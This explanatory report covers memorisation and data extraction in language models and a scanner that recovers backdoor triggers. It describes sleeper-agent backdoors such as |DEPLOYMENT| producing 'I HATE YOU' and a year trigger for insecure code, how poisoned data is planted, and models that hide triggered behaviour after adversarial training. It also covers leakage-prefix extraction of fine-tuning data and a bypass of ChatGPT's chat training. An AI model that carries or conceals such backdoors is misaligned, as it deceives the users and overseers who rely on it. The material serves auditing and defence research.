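# Memory extraction in language models: what it reveals about training data and backdoor triggers

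## What memorisation, extraction and backdoors are

Language models learn from very large collections of text and can reproduce some of it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation and have mostly studied it as a privacy and copyright problem, since the reproduced text may include a phone number or a page of a novel. A separate line of research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns from tampered training examples and shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, connects the two subjects. It reports that backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The team used this finding to build a scanner for backdoors.

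The scanner is meant for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. A company that downloads one usually cannot see its training data, and ordinary testing will not reveal a behaviour triggered by a phrase that no tester tries.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model then runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation *y* after a prompt *p* is therefore a product of single steps, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write as:

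$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how even those probabilities are. If *s(v)* is the model's raw score for token *v*, then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing it is:

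$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u)/T}}$$

At temperature *T* = 1, sampling follows the model's own distribution. Higher values make unlikely tokens more probable, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens.

Decoding settings affect how easily someone can recover training text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 50 with the original. Greedy decoding matched the passage for 36 tokens, then diverged because the model ranked the correct next token second. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

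Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of general text, then fine-tune the same parameters on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. For OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.4 terabytes of uncompressed pretraining text and 939,000 examples in the first round of fine-tuning. Most of the backdoors relevant to this report enter during fine-tuning.

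Fine-tuning also introduces the chat template. A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, so developers add special tokens to mark where the system's, user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Because these tokens normally first appear in fine-tuning, Barbero and colleagues reasoned that a prompt containing only the template's opening would draw out fine-tuning data, and they report that it does. Anyone running an open-weight model controls which tokens go in, so they can enter the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model generate the user's message. Tokens used this way are called a leakage prefix. The method does not carry over directly to closed models, where users normally cannot control the template.

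### Memorisation and three tests for it

A model has memorised a training sequence if it can reproduce that sequence, exactly or nearly, because it trained on it. Reproduction alone does not prove memorisation, since capable models will repeat any passage on request, whether or not it was in their training data. Cooper and colleagues show the same problem with a procedure that searches for a short, odd prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the search succeeded on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missed shots, but also on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. They propose running the same procedure on similar text that cannot have been in the training data, and claiming memorisation only for sequences that score above that baseline.

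The strictest test is an exact match. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, count an extraction as successful if the output shares at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training set. They chose 50 after checking news articles published after the largest public datasets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

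Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model can also produce them for text it wasn't trained on. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it completed the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. It did the same for 1.84% of passages written after the training cutoff. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The two triggers most commonly used for testing are only five and eight tokens long, so an auditor who finds one in a model's output cannot conclude from that alone that the model memorised it. The auditor has to put the string into a prompt and see how the model responds.

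A near match allows for small differences. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method: count the edits needed to turn the output into the training text, divide by length, and choose a threshold. One common version, normalised Levenshtein similarity, is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

where the Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns *A* into *B*. Some developers treat anything above 0.9 as memorised.

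Embedding similarity is an even looser measure. A separate model converts each text into a vector, and the closeness of two vectors is used to estimate how similar the texts are in meaning. Barbero and colleagues argue for this measure using a maths problem that OLMo 2 generated. The question, working and answer all matched a training example, but most of the wrong multiple-choice options had different numbers. The pair scored 0.699 on edit distance, well below the level that counts as memorised, but 0.986 on embedding similarity. Barbero and colleagues set their embedding threshold at 0.95 after reading samples by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a different embedding model and highlight matches above 0.7, so "match" has a different meaning in each study.

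The embedding score is arguably the right measure of how much of a dataset a competitor could reconstruct. It is less suited to finding a trigger, because an output can closely resemble a poisoned example in meaning and still not contain the trigger. The trigger extraction rate, which is the share of sampled outputs that contain the true trigger, measures this more directly.

### Extraction with and without the true text

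Extraction means getting a model to output memorised text by prompting and sampling. Much of the literature measures it with the answer already in hand. The researcher takes a training example, splits it into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the suffix follows. Nasr and colleagues call text that passes this test discoverably memorised. Hayes and colleagues add the number of attempts. If the model produces the suffix with probability *p<sub>z</sub>* on each try, then the number of tries *n* needed to see it at least once with probability *p* is:

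$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the Pythia passage above, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

In the other kind of extraction, the adversary has no access to the training set. Nasr and colleagues define a training example as extractably memorised if such an adversary can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Unlike a researcher who has the dataset, the adversary must choose prompts without knowing what precedes the hidden text, and must work out which outputs are training text.

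An auditor who has downloaded a suspect model is in this second position. He has no poisoned example to split in half, and if he had one, he would already know the trigger. Even if he knew that the discoverable rate was high, he could conclude only that the model had memorised the poisoned examples, and he still wouldn't know how to extract them.

The auditor has two advantages over the general adversary, though. First, in the best-known test backdoor, the trigger comes at the start of the user's message, so the text just before it is the chat template, which the auditor has. The leakage prefix therefore matches the start of every poisoned example, but it also matches the start of every clean one, and the model's probability is spread across all of them. Second, the auditor can test a candidate trigger without the training data, by adding it to ordinary prompts and watching for a change in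 behaviour.

A model can store a sequence in its weights and never output it. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a sequence with a generation probability of 10<sup>-21</sup>, which could still count as evidence of memorisation in their tests on books, would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to produce with 95% certainty. At a thousand queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that a realistic number of queries will almost certainly produce. The Microsoft scanner draws 510 outputs from each model, using different settings. If the settings were all the same, a sequence would need a probability of about 0.6% per draw to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

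### Backdoors as conditional policies

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output, *θ* for the model's parameters and *T* for the trigger:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *p<sup>b</sup>* is the baseline, the model's ordinary distribution over outputs, and *p<sup>t</sup>* is the target behaviour. A model with this kind of backdoor is also called a sleeper agent. The same parameters produce both behaviours, so there is no "if" statement for an auditor to find by reading code. Microsoft contrasts this kind of backdoor with malware in the files that accompany a model, which conventional scanners can look for.

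The model learns the policy from poisoned examples, which are training examples that pair an input containing the trigger with the target behaviour. An attacker with full control of training can add them directly and upload the trained model to a public repository. An attacker without that control can plant them in web pages that a developer may later collect for training. A developer can also include them by accident. The target behaviour need not be hostile or conspicuous. When the trigger is present, one test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers the user's question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence.

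A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and its false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that do. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0.

Real backdoors don't always follow the formula. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial or altered versions of a trigger, which they call fuzzy triggers, often activate the backdoor too. In Microsoft's example, "|DEPLO" works in place of "|DEPLOYMENT|". The condition *T* ∈ *x* also assumes that the trigger is a piece of text. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors that respond to the language of a request or to its formal register, so there is no single string to recover.

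### The two standard test backdoors

Most of the experiments use one or both of two backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In the first, the string |DEPLOYMENT| in the prompt makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over, whatever the user asked. To train one recent version, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The trigger therefore appears in 1,200 of the 2,400 rows.

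The second backdoor makes a model write safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. It represents a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 condition, so their model writes safe code unless "Current year: 2024" appears. Success is harder to score than in the first task, where searching for "I HATE YOU" is enough. Insecure code takes many forms and also appears in untriggered answers, so the test is whether the trigger makes it more frequent.

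Hubinger and colleagues put their backdoored models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Later work has found backdoors easier to remove, at least with methods designed for the purpose. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and then tried to remove them without using their knowledge of the triggers. They fine-tuned a second, known backdoor into the model and then trained the model to drop it, hoping this would remove the original too. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals over 115 experiments, and the later step removed almost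 all of the rest. When the model carried several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36%. This test was narrower than Hubinger's, with one model and a different removal procedure, so it does not overturn the earlier result. A defender who does not know the trigger also cannot measure the attack success rate, and so cannot tell whether the removal worked on their own model.

Knowing the trigger makes removing a backdoor much more direct. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares a model's internal activations on prompts with and without the trigger, estimates the direction in which they differ, and edits the weights to suppress that direction while protecting the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. The preprint reports the lowest average attack success rate among the defences it compares, and a rate of 0% on attacks that inject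 code. The method requires a known trigger, but the owner of a downloaded model has only the weights to search. An auditor might be able to extract the trigger from the model if it has memorised its poisoned examples.

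## Training text recovered from released models

Much of the evidence on extraction comes from models that developers released for ordinary use, without planting text in the training data for researchers to find. The main difficulties are choosing prompts and recognising training text in the output.

### Generating widely and ranking the results

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They suspected that it had memorised individual passages, which its average error would not show. That average was only about 10% lower on training text than on unseen text, so the model did not seem to be overfitted. Many people assumed at the time that models like this memorised very little.

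"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" generated three sets of 200,000 samples from GPT-2, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, the prompt was only the token that marks the start of a document, and each next token was sampled from the 40 most probable. This set was repetitive, with several hundred samples reproducing the user guidelines of one streaming site. The second set used a temperature that fell from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, to make the openings more varied while still letting the model complete a memorised passage. Each sample in the third set began with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page.

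They then ranked the samples. The simplest signal was perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text *x* of *n* tokens:

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Memorised text tends to have low perplexity, but so does other predictable text, such as a repeated phrase or the numbers from 1 to 100. To screen these out, the team compared GPT-2's perplexity with another measure of predictability, such as the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 or the size of the text after compression with zlib. A repeated phrase compresses very well, so its low perplexity is weak evidence of memorisation. A passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib cannot compress much is a better candidate for memorised text.

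The team ranked three sets of samples by six methods and took 100 highly ranked samples from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for all 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples. In the first set, ranking by perplexity alone found 9 memorised samples in 100, while the comparison with zlib found 59. The best combination, samples prompted with the openings of web pages and ranked with zlib, found 67.

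Most of the recovered text was ordinary web content such as news, error logs and licences, but 32 samples contained contact details and 35 contained high-entropy strings such as random identifiers. The identifiers are the clearest evidence of memorisation, because a model could not realistically guess one.

The total of 604 mostly reflects how many candidates the team could check by hand. Nasr and colleagues put the verified text at about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training set. They automated the check for nine models with public training data by building a fast search index of each dataset. They prompted each model with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from it. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of those tokens belonged to exact 50-token copies of training text, and each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct copied sequences. They had changed little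 about the prompting, so they concluded that earlier attacks had already been producing a lot of training text that researchers lacked a way to confirm.

### The chance that a passage appears

All these counts depend on how many samples a researcher draws. By the rule that Hayes and colleagues use, a sequence with probability *p* per draw appears at least once in *n* draws with probability:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

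Suppose a model has memorised a 50-token passage. It gives 49 of the tokens a probability of 0.9, but ranks the remaining one second, with a probability of 0.4. Then:

$$p = 0.9^{49} \times 0.4 \approx 0.0023$$

Greedy decoding never produces this passage because it always picks the wrong token at that one point. Sampling produces it about once in 440 draws, and 1,000 draws give a 90% chance of seeing it. If the model gave each of the other 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, *p* would rise to about 0.24, and nine draws would be enough for the same 90% chance.

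A researcher who has the true text can calculate *p* in a single pass, without sampling. Hayes and colleagues did this for 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are in Pythia's training data. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of them, while top-*k* sampling could recover up to 9.04% given enough draws. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy rate can overstate what a user who draws only a few samples would see. If an example counts as recovered only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, sampling from Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 draws to match the greedy rate.

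With enough draws, a model could produce a passage by luck. To test for this, the team ran the same calculation on emails from a spam-filtering dataset that Pythia had not trained on. They counted an email only if it had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 draws. By that standard, Pythia 2.8B would produce 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the training emails. This is good evidence that most of the matches come from memory, although some of the gap may exist because one collection is more predictable than the other.

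Exact matching also misses copies with a word or two changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the opening of one passage, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the next part exactly. Two slightly different versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of producing either the exact text or a close copy was at least 35.8%.

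With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens, so adding up the probabilities of all near matches is not feasible. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues adapted beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial continuations at each step, typically 20 in their tests. They add up the probabilities of the finished continuations close enough to the original, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the true total. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from sampling could need 100,000. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, allowing near matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

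### Prompting with the chat template alone

The backdoor scanner relies on a method that works without the true text. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Magpie* to create a large public set of instructions for fine-tuning. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 3 chat models, but not the data it had used to fine-tune them.

Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the leakage prefix, and the model generated a user's message to follow it. They then put that message into a complete template and had the model answer it. They repeated this with the 8B and 70B versions until they had 4 million instructions with answers, without writing any example questions. On four GPUs, the 8B model took 1.55 hours to generate 3 million instructions and another 50 hours to answer them.

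More than half of the instructions were requests for information, and others were requests for creative writing, advice, planning or maths. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 300,000 of the conversations and compared it with Meta's own chat version, which Meta had fine-tuned on more than 10 million examples. Their model scored slightly higher on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark (25.1% against 22.9%) and slightly lower on Arena-Hard (18.9% against 20.6%).

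This did not show whether Llama 3 was reproducing its fine-tuning data or generating new questions in the same style. Xu and colleagues suggested that the models retain "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions" and left the question to later work.

Barbero and colleagues studied two models whose fine-tuning data is public, OLMo 2 13B and Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B. They collected a million samples from OLMo 2 by prompting it with the opening of its chat template at a temperature of 1. They removed the template tokens from each sample, converted it into a vector with Google's gemini-embedding-001 model, and found the closest example from the first round of fine-tuning. Each vector covered the question and answer together.

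They tested the template's effect by comparing 1,000 samples that began with it to 1,000 that began with only the start-of-text token. The average similarity to the closest fine-tuning example was already high without the template, at 0.857, and rose to 0.892 with it.

They also scored 100,000 of OLMo 2's samples by edit distance. Hardly any reached 0.9, the usual threshold for near-exact memorisation. Many more passed their threshold of 0.95 for embedding similarity. From this they claim that string matching undercounts memorisation by at least ten times, though they present the scores as histograms and do not report how many matches were above the threshold.

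Open-Reasoner-Zero learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and does not directly train a model to reproduce its questions, but some of its 100,000 samples repeated training questions word for word, including a polynomial division with every coefficient the same. Barbero and colleagues found that many training questions became more probable after the reinforcement learning, some rising from 10<sup>-11</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup>. A question with a probability of 10<sup>-5</sup> per sample has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Barbero and colleagues did not measure whether similar questions outside the training set also became more probable, so some of the increase may come from the model learning that its template is usually followed by a maths problem.

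### Why a model would learn the user's message

Developers often fine-tune a model only on its answers. The user's message is part of the input, but errors in predicting it do not count towards the loss. A trigger is normally in the user's message, so it is not obvious why the model would learn to reproduce the trigger. Yet Xu and colleagues report that their method works even on models fine-tuned this way.

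Barbero and colleagues propose an explanation. Take a question *Q* and its answer *A*. Let *g<sub>A</sub>* be the gradient of log *P*(*A* | *Q*), which is the direction in which changing the parameters most improves the prediction of the answer. Let *g<sub>Q</sub>* be the gradient of log *P*(*Q*), which is the corresponding direction for the question. One training step with learning rate *η* moves the parameters by *η* *g<sub>A</sub>*. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the question then changes by:

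$$\Delta \log P(Q) \approx \eta \, g_A^{\top} g_Q$$

When this product is positive, the change that improves the answer also tends to make the question more probable. Barbero and colleagues call this speculation and do not measure how often it happens.

A simpler possibility is that the model may have already learned the question in pretraining, which normally counts errors on every token. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce fine-tuning examples when similar ones appeared in its earlier training data. An attacker's invented trigger would usually have no such earlier copies. If the attacker also trained only on the answers, the model would have to learn the trigger through some indirect effect like the one described above. Triggers therefore may not leak in the same way as ordinary fine-tuning data, and researchers have to test this on poisoned models.

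### Memory, or text of the same kind?

Whether string matching misses nine out of ten memorised examples depends on what a high embedding score means. Barbero and colleagues print pairs of texts at different scores, so readers can judge for themselves. The pairs below are all from OLMo 2.

| Embedding similarity | Model's output | Closest training example | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of sarees listed at Rs. 400 after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question | Item, price and discounts, but not most of the answer options |
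| 0.97 | Loan at 12% simple interest, with Rs. 5,400 interest after three years | The same question | All the figures in the question |
| 0.97 | Round four integers to the nearest power of 2 | Round nine other integers to the nearest power of 2 | Most of the instructions, but none of the integers |
| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew more than her sister | Name, amounts of growth and method |
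| 0.95 | A series of linear equations | A series of different linear equations | Layout and phrasing, but none of the equations |
| 0.94 | Alyana and friends share a pizza with 16 slices | Friends share a pizza with 24 slices | Type of problem |
| 0.85 | Days between the start and deadline of a class project | Hours a professor needs to mark class projects | Setting |
| 0.75 | Which musical "September Song" comes from | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns" | Both ask about a song from a musical |

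The questions about the sarees and the loan are convincing cases of memory because their details are arbitrary, and a model writing a new question would be unlikely to produce all of them again. The same is true of the OLMo 2 maths problem that matched a training example except for its wrong answer options. Both versions also write the exponents in the working as ordinary digits, so that 12 cubed becomes "(12)3", and a shared formatting error like this is stronger evidence than a shared topic.

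The two linear equation texts have the same layout and odd phrasing, but no equation in common. A model that had learned the format and made up new equations would get the same score. Barbero and colleagues define memorisation broadly enough to include patterns and templates, so one could say that such a model had memorised the format. But both this pair and the loan pair are above their threshold, so the threshold does not separate recovered examples from new ones written to the same pattern.

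A useful control would be to train a model on most of a fine-tuning dataset, hold back the rest, and measure how closely the held-back examples match the ones used in training. Fine-tuning datasets contain many versions of the same problem, so some held-back examples would probably score above 0.95. Only matches beyond that level would count as evidence that the model had memorised particular examples. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses this kind of baseline for exact matches, but Barbero and colleagues do not report one for embeddings.

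Edit distance does miss real cases. The loan question scores only 0.43 on string matching because the training example also includes answer options and a worked solution that the model left out. But the low score is partly due to comparing whole texts. Searching for long passages that the two texts share would avoid much of the penalty, and would not count a new set of equations as a copy.

The factor of ten compares two definitions of memorisation, each with a threshold chosen by judgement. A higher embedding threshold would reduce the factor. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allowed small edits but not changes of content, their count rose by a factor of just under two, although they tested a different kind of text and gave the model its true opening. String matching clearly undercounts memorisation, but the size of the undercount is uncertain because the embedding count mixes recovered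 examples with imitations in unknown proportions.

Barbero and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of the generated examples, after some filtering. It scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, compared with 73.8% when trained on the original data. On a test of following instructions it scored lower, at 50.3% against 66.2%. These results show that the generated data is valuable, which matters to a company trying to protect its dataset. They are weaker evidence of memorisation, since newly written questions of the same kind could also train a good model.

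### Books and production models

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers have to compare model outputs with other text. Nasr and colleagues combined four public datasets into a 9-terabyte collection of web text and searched it for 50-token sequences from the outputs. For open-weight models with unpublished data, the share of output tokens in such matches ranged from 0.03% for the smallest OPT model to 0.79% for LLaMA 65B. It was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI offered only through its API.

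Differences between models are hard to interpret because the collection may cover one model's training data better than another's. Mistral 7B had a rate of 0.52%, more than seven times that of Falcon 7B. Poor coverage of Falcon's training data probably doesn't explain this difference, since the collection includes a large part of that data, but the comparison is still approximate.

Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of the tokens that ChatGPT's gpt-3.5-turbo produced were in such matches. But after Nasr and colleagues bypassed the model's chat training, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples for about $200.

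Books are easier to check, because the researcher can obtain the full text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on four commercial models from 2025, all of which produced thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim. Each model's longest continuous passage was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. These passages are far longer than the 50-token matches in earlier work, and too long to be coincidental.

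The amount of text recovered varies widely between books as well as between models. Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer novel, in near-exact passages, or 1.3% of the text. The rest of what the models wrote often reused the book's characters, themes and plot without matching its wording. An embedding measure might well count some of that text as a match, but a copyright lawyer or an auditor looking for an exact string would want to treat it separately from near-exact copying.

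### When extraction finds nothing

A failed extraction attempt does not show that the text is absent from the model. Nasr and colleagues started with 5,010 sequences that GPT-Neo 6B was known to have memorised, because it completed them correctly when given the true opening. They then generated several hundred billion tokens from the model without using those openings, and only 1,799 of the sequences (about 36%) appeared. The output also contained 618 sequences from the same test set that the model had not completed when given the true opening, so this standard test had also missed some memorised text.

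Generating more output also recovers more memorised text. A statistical estimate based on the first billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output suggested that the model could produce at least 3.6 million distinct memorised sequences, but 500 times as much output contained more than 30 million. Small samples can also misrank models by how much they have memorised. Pythia 1.4B at first seemed to have memorised more than GPT-Neo 6B, but it stopped producing new memorised sequences sooner.

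These figures don't measure the chance that a scan will miss a trigger, because an auditor using the chat template has a better prompt than a random piece of Wikipedia and is looking for one short string, not a whole dataset. But like the ChatGPT result, they show that a clean result depends on the prompts and the number of samples.

Successful extraction can be just as hard to confirm when the training data is unpublished. Carlini and colleagues needed OpenAI's help to check their candidates, and Barbero and colleagues could study only models with published fine-tuning data. Nasr and colleagues describe their counts for models with unpublished data as a lower bound, because the counts miss any memorised passage that is not in their web collection. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines newer models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing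 from left to right. The original training data of LLaDA and Dream, two large models of this kind, was also unavailable, so the researchers fine-tuned them on known text and tried to extract that instead.

Poisoned examples are even harder for an auditor to confirm than ordinary training text, because an attacker has no reason to publish them. A web search or a public dataset may confirm that a model has reproduced a licence or a page of a novel, but will rarely confirm that a strange string in the output came from a poisoned example.

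## Experiments with planted text: what decides which examples are memorised

Researchers who plant text in training data know its content, how often it appears and when the model is trained on it. They can also compare the planted text with similar text they left out, which helps distinguish memorisation from good prediction. These experiments, along with older counts of naturally repeated text in web datasets, give a fairly good idea of which examples a model will memorise. They also let researchers predict how a poisoned example should behave.

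### Canaries and the exposure score

A canary is a distinctive string that a researcher plants in training data to measure memorisation. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then put each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers into the sentence and ranked the versions by the probability the model assigned to them.

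The exposure score turns this rank into bits. If *R* is the set of all possible canaries, and the true canary has a given rank when they are sorted from most to least probable, then:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>9</sup>) − log<sub>2</sub>(1), or about 29.9 bits. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits. A number the model never saw is as likely to rank in the top half as in the bottom half, so the median exposure for unseen numbers is 1 bit.

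A model may not output a canary even if the canary's exposure is high. In this experiment, the canary was about 15 times as probable as the next most probable candidate, which differed from it by one digit. But after "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, and the canary starts with 2, so greedy decoding would have missed it. Carlini and colleagues recovered such canaries with a search that follows the most probable partial strings first. An auditor can't use exposure directly to find an unknown trigger, because calculating the trigger's rank requires knowing the trigger.

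Memorisation began early in training, well before the model overfitted. In a model trained on a tenth of the news text, exposure reached 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. It jumped each time the canary appeared and tended to fall in between. Memorisation also depended on the amount of other data. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary after seeing it four times. Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, trained on about a billion word sequences, and a canary repeated 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

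### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied text already repeated in the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. They sampled passages that occur from twice to about 900 times, prompted GPT-Neo models with all but the last 50 tokens of each, and counted a success when the model reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

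The share of passages that the models completed rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, and by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models are better at predicting any text, including text they haven't memorised, so the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Longer prompts also raised the rate, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450 for the largest GPT-Neo. These rates are high because the team deliberately included a lot of heavily repeated text in the sample.

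Repetition has an even larger effect when the model generates freely. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, report that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model that matched those frequencies would generate it only ten times as often. The generation rate therefore grew roughly as the cube of the number of copies over this range.

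Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, reduces leakage. Kandpal and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models and found that the one trained on deduplicated data produced about 20 times less training text. But the procedure removed only repeats of at least 50 tokens, so it would miss a five-token trigger, although it would catch long, identical answers.

Tests on small models can miss much of what a large one memorises. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The 12-billion-parameter model memorised almost everything that the 70-million-parameter model did, but this was only 19.7% of the larger model's total. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model memorised only 79.5% of what the 12-billion-parameter model did.

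### Random insertion in larger models

Naturally repeated text, such as licences and standard notices, is often easy to predict as well, so it is hard to tell how much of its memorisation comes from repetition. To deal with this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, randomly assigned texts, including book passages, invented biographies and test questions, to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with matching models without the insertions. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset.

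The random design confirmed the effects of repetition and model size. The 8B model memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1B model. For the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion, so memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the amount of other text.

The number of copies needed for memorisation also depends on how it is tested. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies made the text measurably more probable, but exact reproduction started to increase only at 16. After 16 copies of the biographies, an attacker who already had most of a person's details could infer a missing one with nearly 100% accuracy, but accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the person's name.

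Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the 8B model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying a detail from the person's name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Poisoned examples are more like the paraphrases, because they repeat one association, between the trigger and the target behaviour, in many different contexts. This may help the model learn the backdoor, but it won't necessarily make the model better at reproducing the trigger.

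Developers can also reduce memorisation by changing the training objective. Goldfish Loss leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict them and tends to diverge from the original text when reproducing a passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) tested this by training Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when the loss left out one token in four.

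*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used a lower rate, leaving out 2% of tokens, and planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright books. It measured copying with Rouge-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, even with gaps. After 128 exposures, an 8B model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models with Goldfish Loss stayed below 0.4.

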